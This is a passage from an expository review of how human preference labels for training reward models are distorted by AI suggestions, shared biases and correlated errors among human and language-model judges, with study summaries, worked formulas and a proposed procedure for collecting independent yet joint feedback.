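Lack of effort is unlikely to fully explain this. In another test, the team offered labelers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 percent of their answers were right. With the bonus, unassisted accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong rose from about 61 to 67 percent. But labelers who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted labelers with the same bonus. All forms of assistance increased the time spent per sentence, so labelers weren't just accepting verdicts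 to finish sooner.

### When the verdict is wrong but the evidence is right

Jain and colleagues point out a limit in their definition of over-reliance. They sorted sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, without checking its quotations and intermediate steps for errors.

Suppose a sentence gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. The assistant finds a reliable page that confirms the date, but confuses the opening year with the year construction began and calls the sentence inaccurate. A labeler who sees only the quotation from that page can correctly mark the sentence as accurate. The experiment would count the assistant as wrong here, although everything the labeler saw was true.

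The 64.0 percent score therefore doesn't show that labelers can resist misleading evidence. The team's software checked that quotations appeared word for word in the search results, which rules out invented text but not selective quotation. A harder test would give labelers real quotations that omit a crucial qualification or come from unreliable pages. Until someone runs that test, the case for showing labelers evidence depends on the evidence being mostly sound.

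### Explanations and evidence in other studies

Explanations have a mixed record of helping people judge AI advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations had failed to produce appropriate reliance in most experiments and had made it worse in many. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident after reading explanations but were no more accurate than with the prediction alone.

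A study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared explanations directly with evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only a language model's explanation. The published accuracy and acceptance rates imply how often each group accepted right and wrong details:

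| What people saw | Accuracy | Right details accepted | Wrong details accepted | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% | 33.0 |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% | 25.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations missed far more errors. They also put more trust in the AI that had extracted the details, although they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

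This was a severe test of explanations. The researchers prompted the model to justify each detail, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants also had no article to check the answer against. Irons and colleagues note that explanations might do less harm if they gave the case for and against each detail.

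An AI's output may mislead people less when they can easily check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdict on a claim and its confidence, and could open two supporting documents in the same window. They chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used wrong verdicts 36 percent of the time without an explanation, 39 percent with one that justified the verdict, and 32 percent with one that explained the AI's uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance.

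Participants who had an explanation were less likely to open all the documents. Only 55 to 57 percent of them did, compared with 83 percent of those without one. Opening fewer documents did not clearly hurt their decisions here, but it could on an item where the explanation leaves something out.

Warren and colleagues' result suggests that adding an explanation to a verdict does little further harm when people can check the verdict. It doesn't show how much harm the verdict itself does, because everyone in the experiment saw one, and the 36 percent may already include some over-reliance. The result therefore need not conflict with that of Jain and colleagues, whose labelers over-relied even with the evidence on the screen.

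### Practiced labelers

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of their experiment with labelers from the same pool, who had more practice at checking facts. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3 to 74.1 percent, slightly above what less practiced labelers had achieved with quoted evidence. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent.

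Practiced labelers may be able to find the same evidence on their own, and they have little to learn from verdicts that are right only 60.5 percent of the time. But the team did not follow the same labelers over time, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker labelers leaving the pool.

Practice may explain part of the team's most encouraging result. In a separate round, the combined system reached 91.3 percent accuracy using majority votes from labelers who saw quoted evidence, compared with 89.3 percent using unassisted labelers in the first round. But people who had taken part before could join the later round. In a direct comparison of practiced labelers, the combined system scored 90.3 percent without help and 90.5 percent with evidence. A display that helps new labelers may therefore be useless or even harmful a few months later.

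### Showing labelers the true reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested a comparable display on preference labels. Participants compared two short routes that a van took on a grid. They had already learned that each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. This scoring was the true reward, so the researchers could calculate exactly how good each route was.

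There were two reasonable ways to judge a route. Partial return is the score earned so far. Regret is how much the van has lost compared with the best possible play:

regret = best possible score from the start - (score so far + best score still possible)

Suppose the best possible score from the start is 44. One route picks up coins and scores -1, but the van can then earn at most 41 more, for a total of 40 and a regret of 4. The other route scores -3, but the van can then earn up to 47 more, for a total of 44 and a regret of 0. A labeler who judges by the score so far prefers the first route, and one who judges by regret prefers the second.

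While choosing, 39 people saw each route's partial return, 43 saw its regret and the figures used to calculate it, and a control group of 42 saw neither. The researchers asked everyone which route showed better behavior and did not tell them to use the numbers. Choices agreed with partial return 48.6 percent of the time in the control group and 75.3 percent among people who saw it. For regret, agreement was 55.9 percent and 75.8 percent. These shifts, about 1.2 and 0.9 in log-odds, are similar to the effect of GPT-4's suggestions on crowdworkers.

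The displayed numbers were always correct, so this experiment can't show whether people would have followed false ones. Some participants may have used the display to avoid arithmetic they would have done badly. But the two displays shifted labels in different directions, even though both were correct. A developer can therefore steer preference labels just by choosing which correct number to display.

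### The case for influencing labelers on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this kind of influence can be useful. If the algorithm that fits the reward model assumes that people judge by partial return but they actually judge by regret, it will misinterpret their labels and may learn the wrong reward. Developers usually look for a more realistic assumption. They could instead persuade labelers to choose the way the algorithm assumes, without changing what the labelers value.

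Winning the lottery is better than losing when judged by partial return, but buying the ticket was a mistake either way when judged by regret. Neither judgment is wrong, but an algorithm that learns from preference labels has to be designed for the one they express. In the driving game, labels from people who had seen the relevant number, partial return or regret, usually produced a reward model that led to near-optimal driving more often than labels from the control group.

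A real project has no true reward to display, because if it had one, it would not need preference labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the display as a proof of concept. A developer could show the current reward model's score instead, but labelers who followed it would reproduce the errors their labels were meant to correct.

The team also tried two methods that don't require the true reward during labeling. One was to teach labelers a rule and ask them to apply it. With ten people per group, agreement with partial return was 75.5 percent with training versus 53.7 percent without it, and agreement with regret was 75.4 percent versus 68.8 percent. When people labeled a different game after training on the van game, the training worked for partial return but not for regret, which they found harder to calculate.

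Following the rule more closely did not always lead to better reward models. Labels from people trained on partial return in the original game produced relatively poor ones. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), these people rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who had learned the regret rule. Labelers can evidently apply a rule they only partly agree with, so their labels may not show what they prefer.

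The other method changed only the question. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" raised agreement with partial return from 54.8 to 65.2 percent, with nine people per group. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect on agreement with regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question written to encourage one rule significantly moved labels toward another. A developer who rewords a question would therefore need to test how the new wording affects labels.

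Training labelers to follow a rule is appropriate when they are meant to apply the designers' standards, which Coyne calls the extension model, but not when their labels are meant to show what the public wants.

### Where no answer is correct

The measures of over-reliance described above all require researchers to know when the model was wrong. When a labeler chooses between a warm reply and a practical one, there may be nothing to check the model's verdict against. If the labeler switches to the practical reply after seeing the verdict, they may have noticed a real advantage or simply deferred to the model.

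Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review simpler measures that can still be calculated. Agreement is how often the final answer matches the model's. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the model's. Weight of advice, which is the same as the anchor weight, is how far people move toward the model's answer on a numerical scale. These measures show how much labels change, but not whether they improve.

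For tasks with no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes, such as whether people who relied on a model achieved their goals. This is hard to apply to labeling, because the outcome that matters is how well the trained model serves its users. That depends on thousands of labels and can't easily be traced to what one labeler saw.

A researcher can isolate the influence of displayed verdicts by choosing them at random, as in some of the anchoring experiments. But the unassisted labels still couldn't serve as the truth, because some of them may reflect no real preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. When labelers have no real preference, a displayed verdict can make their random answers look like a shared preference.

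The fact-checking results should apply best to preference labels that depend on checkable claims. For example, if labelers are comparing two programs and only one crashes, they can draw their own conclusion from a test log, much as they could from a quotation when checking a fact.

Evidence is less neutral on matters of taste. Highlighting the sentence in which a reply acknowledges someone's distress makes warmth easier to think of, but doesn't settle whether warmth matters more than practical advice. Even though the quotation is accurate, it could sway the label as the displayed numbers did in the driving game.

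It is also unclear whether a model's verdicts would influence preferences more or less than factual judgments. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice changed people's moral judgments even when the advice was inconsistent. It also cites work suggesting that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. The labeler's certainty probably matters too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence before seeing the advice was associated with about 42 percent lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. If the same holds for preferences, displayed verdicts will change the most labels on close pairs, as other anchors do.

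## What dependent labels do to datasets and reward models

When labelers move toward the same vote or the same model suggestion, their labels share errors. Five such labels give a developer less information than five independent ones, and any reward model trained on them learns the shared errors. Simple formulas describe both effects. Most recent experiments on these effects use language models as judges, but the problem is the same for people.

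### The effective number of labels

The effective number of labels is how many independent labels would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. Suppose n labelers rate an item, each labeler's error has variance v, and the errors of any two labelers have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

v × (1 + (n - 1) × ρ) / n

For m independent labelers it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

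m = n / (1 + (n - 1) × ρ)

Leslie Kish gave this formula in a 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Five labels with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and ten with ρ = 0.3 are worth 2.7. Adding labelers soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Labels collected | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
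| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Even a moderate anchor makes votes noticeably less independent. In the earlier example, labelers would each choose A 55 percent of the time alone, and an anchor shifted their log-odds by 1.0. If the anchor favors A on half of these items and B on the other half, the correlation between their votes is about 0.21, so five votes are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones.

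The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item. It does not account for a constant error, such as every rating being half a star too high because of the display.

### High agreement without higher accuracy

Suppose five labelers, each right 70 percent of the time, all choose A, and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand. If the labelers judged independently, each vote multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, so five votes give odds of 69 to 1, or a probability of 98.6 percent. If four of them copied the first, the dataset contains the same five votes, but the probability is only 70 percent.

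Copying among labelers matters for developers who keep only unanimous items to get cleaner data. With independent labelers, about 17 percent of items would pass this filter, and 98.6 percent of their labels would be right. If four labelers copied the first, every item would pass and 30 percent of the labels would be wrong.

Agreement statistics have the same weakness. Cohen's kappa, a common one, measures how far two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce:

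kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

If two independent labelers are each right 70 percent of the time on balanced A-or-B items, they agree on 58 percent of them. Chance agreement is 50 percent, so kappa is 0.16. If the second labeler copies the first on half the items, they agree on 79 percent and kappa rises to 0.58, even though each is still right 70 percent of the time.

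Higher agreement can accompany higher accuracy, as it did when students sorted tweets with suggestions from a nearly perfect model. But kappa would have risen just as much if the students had followed a less accurate model.

### Correlated judges that never see one another

Labelers can make correlated errors even when they can't see each other's votes. If the guidelines tell them to prefer answers that cite sources, several labelers working alone may all reward the same invented citation. Language models can share training data as well as instructions, and researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

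In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model saw another's answers. In the main test, the models judged 1,000 items, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent votes.

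Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets, one of which, RewardBench, asks which of two AI responses is better:

| Task | Effective votes, out of 9 | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single model | Predicted majority accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between sentences, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
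| Choosing between two hypotheses | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI response | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimous agreement among the models was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if they had judged independently. In the main test, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

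Some of this correlation could arise because certain items are hard for everyone. To check, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the 0.39. Items that people find easy may still be hard for every model, but adding judges would then help just as little.

The paper also estimates that human panels are about twice as independent, with ten labels worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favors people because Kohli drew the human labels at random from each item's overall results. The estimate therefore includes only the dependence that arises because some items are harder than others, and misses any that comes from copying or shared background among particular labelers.

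*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar overlap when it compared hundreds of models on public benchmarks. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so more accurate judges won't necessarily be more independent.

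*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

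These comparisons show that nine or fifteen votes can add almost nothing to one good judge. They don't mean that one judge is always the better choice, because a developer would need some known answers to find the best single model.

### When aggregation methods assume independence

A developer can give more weight to votes from more reliable labelers. The best-known method, published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, estimates reliability without known answers. It starts with estimated labels, often from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate each labeler's error rates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving reliable labelers more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The method assumes that, for any given right answer, labelers err independently.

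Copying can make the method fail badly. Suppose three of five labelers always give the same answer, which is right 70 percent of the time, while the other two work independently and are each right 80 percent of the time. The three always form the majority, so the method's first estimate rates them as perfect and the two better labelers as only 62 percent accurate. The method then gives all the weight to the three copiers, and the final labels are 70 percent accurate, worse than either independent labeler alone.

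*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that knowing every judge's true error rates may not be enough to find the right label. In its example with three judges, a method that assumes the judges are independent gives a 96.8 percent chance that the right label is 1. The correct chance is 3.8 percent, which accounts for how the judges tend to agree or disagree with each other. The example is contrived, because two of the three judges are wrong most of the time.

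Their main theorem covers judges who are all better than chance. They vote fairly independently on some items, but on others nearly all of them give the same answer, which is usually right but sometimes wrong. A method that assumes independence treats this near-unanimity as overwhelming evidence. If half the items are of the second kind and the judges agree on the wrong answer for 20 percent of those, the method gets 10 percent of all items wrong, however many judges the developer adds. A method that models the dependence can do better, because in this setup the level of agreement shows which kind of item it is.

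The same paper tested six language models as judges, using a model of how pairs of judges tend to vote together:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Best method that models dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation can't overcome correlation. In Kohli's main test, the Dawid-Skene method was 70.7 percent accurate, slightly worse than a majority vote, and no stable method closed more than 11 percent of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. But the stable methods in that comparison didn't model dependence. The one method that did, by weighting judges according to their correlations, closed about a fifth of the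 gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on another dataset. It seems safer to conclude that modeling dependence can help, but that the benefit varies and requires plenty of data.

Correlated labels are a problem in human crowds too. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, argued that existing methods did not adequately account for correlations between workers. Their method, which does, had the highest average accuracy of the ten methods compared across 17 real datasets.

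*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and hidden influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. Its method separates these statistically, and it reduced error by up to 26.8 percent across 12 benchmarks. For continuous scores, the method assumes by default that the strongest shared influence is quality. If every labeler saw the same suggestion, that suggestion could be the strongest influence, and the method would treat it as quality. The paper proposes using a small set of human-rated items when the default may fail, but this would help here only if the people rating those items hadn't seen the suggestion.

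### Checking a label again

Many projects send a doubtful label to another reviewer. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) proved in *JABER* that repeating such checks can make a developer increasingly sure of a wrong label. Their motivating example is a preference label that favors the longer of two responses. Reviewers who also favor long responses may approve the label for that reason alone.

Suppose unbiased reviewers approve a right label 73 percent of the time and a wrong one 27 percent of the time (log-odds of 1 and -1). Now suppose the reviewers share a preference for long answers, which adds 2 to the log-odds that they approve a particular wrong label. They will approve it 73 percent of the time, as often as unbiased reviewers approve a right one. If seven of ten reviewers approve, a developer who starts from even odds and assumes the reviews are independent will be 98 percent sure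 the label is right. With more reviews, that confidence approaches 100 percent. The proof applies to any case in which the bias is stronger, on the log-odds scale, than the reviewers' ability to tell right from wrong.

Yang and colleagues instead jointly track the chance that the label is right and the chance that a bias is present. In this example, a developer who starts out 70 percent sure of the label and sees a 30 percent chance of bias would settle at about 84 percent, no matter how many reviews come in. More reviews of the same kind can't resolve the remaining doubt, so the system may pay for a new label or a more independent judge.

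They tested this on 40 factual claims, with language models as reviewers. One claim was about the publication date of *The Hobbit*, which the background text gave as September 22, 1937, one day late. The first two models followed the background text and changed a correct label to a wrong one. The system then sent the claim to a third model, which looked up the evidence without seeing the background text and restored the correct label.

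The measured gains are modest. In simulations, the method cut the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65 percent compared with tracking correctness and bias separately, and by 10.05 percent compared with planning only one step ahead. On the 40 claims, the method and both of these alternatives made no errors, and the method that assumed independence made only one. A fixed sequence of checks using the same probabilities performed identically. With lower penalties for errors and unresolved items, the method's cost was 19 percent higher than that of tracking correctness and bias separately.

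On the adversarial items in LLMBar, a set of preference comparisons, further model judgments supported the first choice 68.8 percent of the time when it was right and 68.5 percent of the time when it was wrong. An extra judgment of this kind therefore gives a developer almost no information about whether the first choice was right.

### From labels to reward scores

Independent mistakes and shared mistakes affect a reward model differently. Suppose answer A should score 2 points higher than answer B, so careful labelers choose A 88 percent of the time. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random, A's share falls to 73 percent and the gap the model learns shrinks to about 1 point. A still scores higher, and the developer can offset the noise with more data.

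Suppose instead that a displayed suggestion always favors the longer answer and adds 1.0 to the log-odds of choosing it. The reward model learns to give longer answers an extra point. A short answer that should score half a point higher than a longer one will score half a point lower, and collecting more of these labels won't correct the error.

Noise can also increase the effect of a small shared bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judge whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new groups.

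People's answers had been right only 63 percent of the time, and further tests suggested that this noise caused the amplification. When the researchers trained the classifier on accurate labels with a 3-point bias toward "more sad", it showed the same 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it chose "more sad" every time. The random labels gave the classifier nothing else to learn from, so it could predict them best by always giving the slightly more common answer.

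A reward model scores answers rather than just picking a winner, so it could accurately represent a 53 to 47 split as a small difference in score, the same difference that strained labelers produced in the earlier example. But developers then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. If two styles of answer differ only by that small amount, the language model may come to use the favored style far more than 53 percent of the time.

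Developers can try to trace such errors back to individual labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each training label affects a reward model's results. When human annotators checked 100 labels that this method had flagged as suspicious, they found 47 mistakes. Those labels weren't a random sample, so the figure doesn't mean that 47 percent of the dataset was wrong.

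### Feedback loops

Errors can accumulate when labelers see the score of the model they are helping to improve. Suppose a developer displays the current reward model's scores, collects new ratings, trains the next reward model on them and repeats the process. If ratings move a share w of the way toward the displayed score, they take on that share of its error. If each round of training also adds a fresh error d, then

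new error = d + w × old error

Over many rounds the error approaches d / (1 - w). With d = 0.1 and w = 0.6, the error is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.196 in the first three rounds and approaches 0.25. With w = 0.35, the weight measured for predicted ratings of jokes, it approaches 0.154. If labelers don't see the score, the error stays at 0.10.

This is an idealized illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities over successive reward models. It assumes that:

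- labelers would be right on average without the score;
- w and d stay the same in every round;
- the fresh error always points the same way, for example toward overrating long answers;
- each reward model learns only from the latest ratings and reproduces their average error exactly, apart from d.

Changing these assumptions can change the result a lot. If the fresh errors are random in direction, they partly cancel, and with w = 0.6 the typical error ends only 25 percent larger than it would be without the display. If the fresh error comes from the labelers' own bias, the loop adds no error in the long run. Labelers who would overrate long answers by 0.25 without seeing any score contribute 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 per round, so the error again approaches 0.25.

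The loop is more dangerous if training amplifies errors. Glickman and Sharot's classifier amplified a 3-point bias about fivefold, to 15 points. If every reward model multiplied the error in its training ratings by five, any w of 0.2 or more would make the error grow until something else stopped it.

Their experiment also tested how the biased classifier affected people. A new group of 50 people judged the faces, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. They did so on about a third of the trials where the classifier disagreed with them. Their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's answer for that trial, also shifted over time, from "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time at baseline to 61.4 percent in the last block of trials.

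For preference labeling, the change in first answers is the most worrying part, because even a saved first answer may reflect suggestions the labeler saw on earlier items.

A chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias. People who studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, not detectably more than the first group. Those who then interacted with this second group did not become more biased. The chain with the classifier did amplify the bias, partly because the classifier was more biased than people and partly because people believed it was an AI. Among people told that the classifier's answers came from a person, the final rate of "more sad" answers was 55.3 percent instead of 61.4.

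Displaying a model's answers can also improve people's own judgments. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than a biased one's, although both affected them about equally.

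The researchers did not train another classifier on the third group's answers, so the experiment shows only one round of the loop, not whether the effect grows with repetition. The tasks were also quick judgments that had right answers. No published experiment appears to have repeated such a loop with preference labels and reward models.

### Minority views

People often disagree because they want different things, though the calculations so far treat disagreement as error. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer a brief reply and 40 percent a detailed one. If labelers see that most people chose the brief reply, and this adds 1.0 to their log-odds of choosing it, 80 percent of them will choose it. The detailed reply's share of the labels falls by half, and the gap between the two replies' fitted scores grows from 0.4 to 1.4. If the developer takes a majority vote of five labelers on each such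 item, the brief reply wins 94 percent of the time instead of 68 percent.

A language model trained to maximize the score might favor brief replies in either case. But with independent labels, the developer could at least see the split, which cascades hide even more, and could then train the model to ask or to adapt.

The closest evidence comes from Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4's suggestions. In a preliminary test without suggestions, crowdworkers reached only low to medium agreement, which the researchers considered unsurprising for such a subjective task. Some of the labels the suggestions displaced may therefore have been reasonable minority readings, but the experiment can't show how many.

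A panel of models used in place of people won't reliably show where people disagree. In Kohli's main test, the correlation between disagreement among the nine models and disagreement among people on the same items was only 0.30.

Methods that correct for dependence could make the loss worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to research showing that differences between annotators are often systematic. Labelers who share a religion or a dialect may consistently prefer answers that others dislike. A statistical method that estimates one true quality can treat their agreement as a shared bias. Zhao and colleagues expect hidden influences to be weaker than quality or concentrated in some of the judges, and a minority's sincere preference fits that description too. The small set of human-rated items they suggest as a safeguard wouldn't help if the raters came from the majority.

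## Collecting feedback jointly while keeping independent judgements

Developers sometimes want labelers to converge. For example, a company that wants its assistant to sound neutral needs its labelers to share one idea of neutrality. What labelers should see depends on what their labels are for, and Coyne's three roles (extension, evidence and authority) are a good place to start. Coyne sets no rules about what labelers may see, but some follow fairly directly from each role.

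### When labelers should converge

In the extension role, labelers answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. Labelers can therefore see the designers' rulings and worked examples at any time. A colleague's vote is less useful because the colleague may also have misread the instructions.

It is usually better to settle the instructions before labeling starts. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) proposes having crowd workers first look for examples that the instructions don't clearly resolve. The person running the project labels some of these examples and adds them to the instructions, and workers then label the data. This process improved the accuracy of the labels.

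Labelers in the evidence role may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, labelers should answer independently and then share what they found. If one of them has looked up the dose, the others should change their answers. But if the question is whether people find a song lyric offensive, the labelers are a sample of the population and should never see each other's votes. For such questions, Coyne recommends recording the percentage on each side and not using agreement between labelers as a test of quality.

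In the authority role, labelers help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, like a "mini-legislature". Coyne argues that choosing them for their agreement with the designers, or training them on the designers' examples, would defeat the purpose. Legislatures debate, so these labelers could reasonably hear one another's arguments, but they shouldn't see the company's preferred answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset from 3,603 people in five countries. Their instructions included "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value."

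Projects often mix these roles. Coyne's example is Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF, in which crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves but also had a Slack channel for hard cases. The channel diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers' own, though Coyne says it may have been necessary in practice. Coyne recommends splitting a task into separate questions. For a reply about medicine, labelers could judge the tone by company guidelines and the dose by evidence, with different rules for each question about what they see.

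### What discussion adds

Discussion has helped most on hard factual questions. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The official rules are counterintuitive because holding national office in a country counts as living there, but working in a city doesn't. Workers in one group only answered, while those in the other also justified each answer, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their answer.

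The second group was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the first. Workers who had to justify their answers were already right 66 percent of the time before reading any counterarguments, so more than half of the gain came before that step. However, Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the two groups attracted different kinds of workers.

Arguments can also mislead people. In an early version, bad arguments led almost as many workers to abandon right answers as good arguments led to correct wrong ones. The main test used arguments from the most accurate workers in an earlier run. When the researchers wrote the arguments themselves, workers changed 46 percent of their answers instead of 20 percent, but the changes were no more likely to be correct.

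The complete system asked for justifications only when needed and kept workers who wrote more complex ones. For the same budget, it reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 58 percent for a majority vote and 64 percent for a vote weighted by workers' estimated reliability. Workers took a median of 25 minutes instead of 15 to complete twenty sentences. The researchers had chosen these sentences because people often got them wrong, so a typical dataset would probably benefit less.

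*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested live discussion on the same kind of question and on whether product reviews were sarcastic. Workers first answered alone, gave their confidence and highlighted evidence. The software then put them in groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of text chat under pseudonyms, each worker privately chose a final label or marked the item "irresolvable".

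Discussion improved individual accuracy on the factual task. Workers who saw the others' votes but couldn't discuss them did not measurably improve, and neither did workers who answered again on their own. These two groups had only 26 and 24 people, so seeing the votes might have had an effect too small for the study to detect.

Schaekermann and colleagues also conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because groups split two to one were about as likely to adopt the majority's answer as not. But the groups that didn't adopt it include some that never agreed, so the result doesn't show that a lone dissenter was as persuasive as the other two members. They also offered a bonus when everyone in a group chose the expert answer, which may have encouraged agreement.

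The size of the benefit is uncertain. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues later analyzed the published data and found that accuracy on 21 factual items rose only from 47.2 to 48.9 percent. Their calculation includes some labels that nobody needed to discuss and uses a different measure of accuracy. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) report a gain of 16.7 percentage points from live discussion over several turns, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems that showed workers a single counterargument.

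Live discussion is slow and hard to organize. In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, workers spent about an hour on ten items, spread over four sessions that started an hour apart. The researchers excluded 26 percent of groups because too few members came back.

*Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the other workers with a language model that questioned people about their reasons. Accuracy on the same 21 factual items rose from 53.5 to 64.8 percent, a net gain of only eight correct labels out of 71. The comparison with the 2018 study is between different people recruited years apart.

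The questioning may also have simply made people stricter. Most initial errors came from seeing a relation that the sentence didn't state, and nearly all the improvement came from removing these. Missing a stated relation became slightly more common. On a task where people usually miss things, the same questions might make labels less accurate.

Across both tasks, the share of labels that people felt very sure about rose from 58 to 85 percent. The model tended to approve a label once the person had defended it, so some of that confidence may have come from its approval. The model removed the waiting, but people still spent almost eight minutes per item.

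A model that only asks questions can also influence opinions. In *Beyond argumentation*, a model prompted people to explain their views on American policy issues. Those with extreme positions on one form of gun regulation became more moderate than people who did reflective writing instead. Such a shift would be a problem if the labels are meant to record what the public already thinks.

Another option is to have some people discuss and others label. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), one group of crowdworkers discussed items to produce guidelines, and a separate group used those guidelines to label alone. The hour-long discussions covered ten items and cost $20 per person, while labels cost 30 to 50 cents each. Reusing the guidelines can spread the cost of discussion over more labels, but the discussion group's views still influence every label.

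### A procedure for joint feedback

For questions where labelers can learn from one another, a team could use this procedure:

1. Before labeling starts, the team decides how it will use first and revised labels.
2. Each labeler privately records a label and a short reason.
3. Once everyone assigned to the item has answered, they see one another's reasons and evidence, but not the votes.
4. They then see the votes, without names.
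5. Each labeler privately keeps or changes the label.
6. The software saves both labels and a record of what was on the screen for each.

No published study appears to have tested this whole sequence on preference labels. The evidence is better for some steps than for others.

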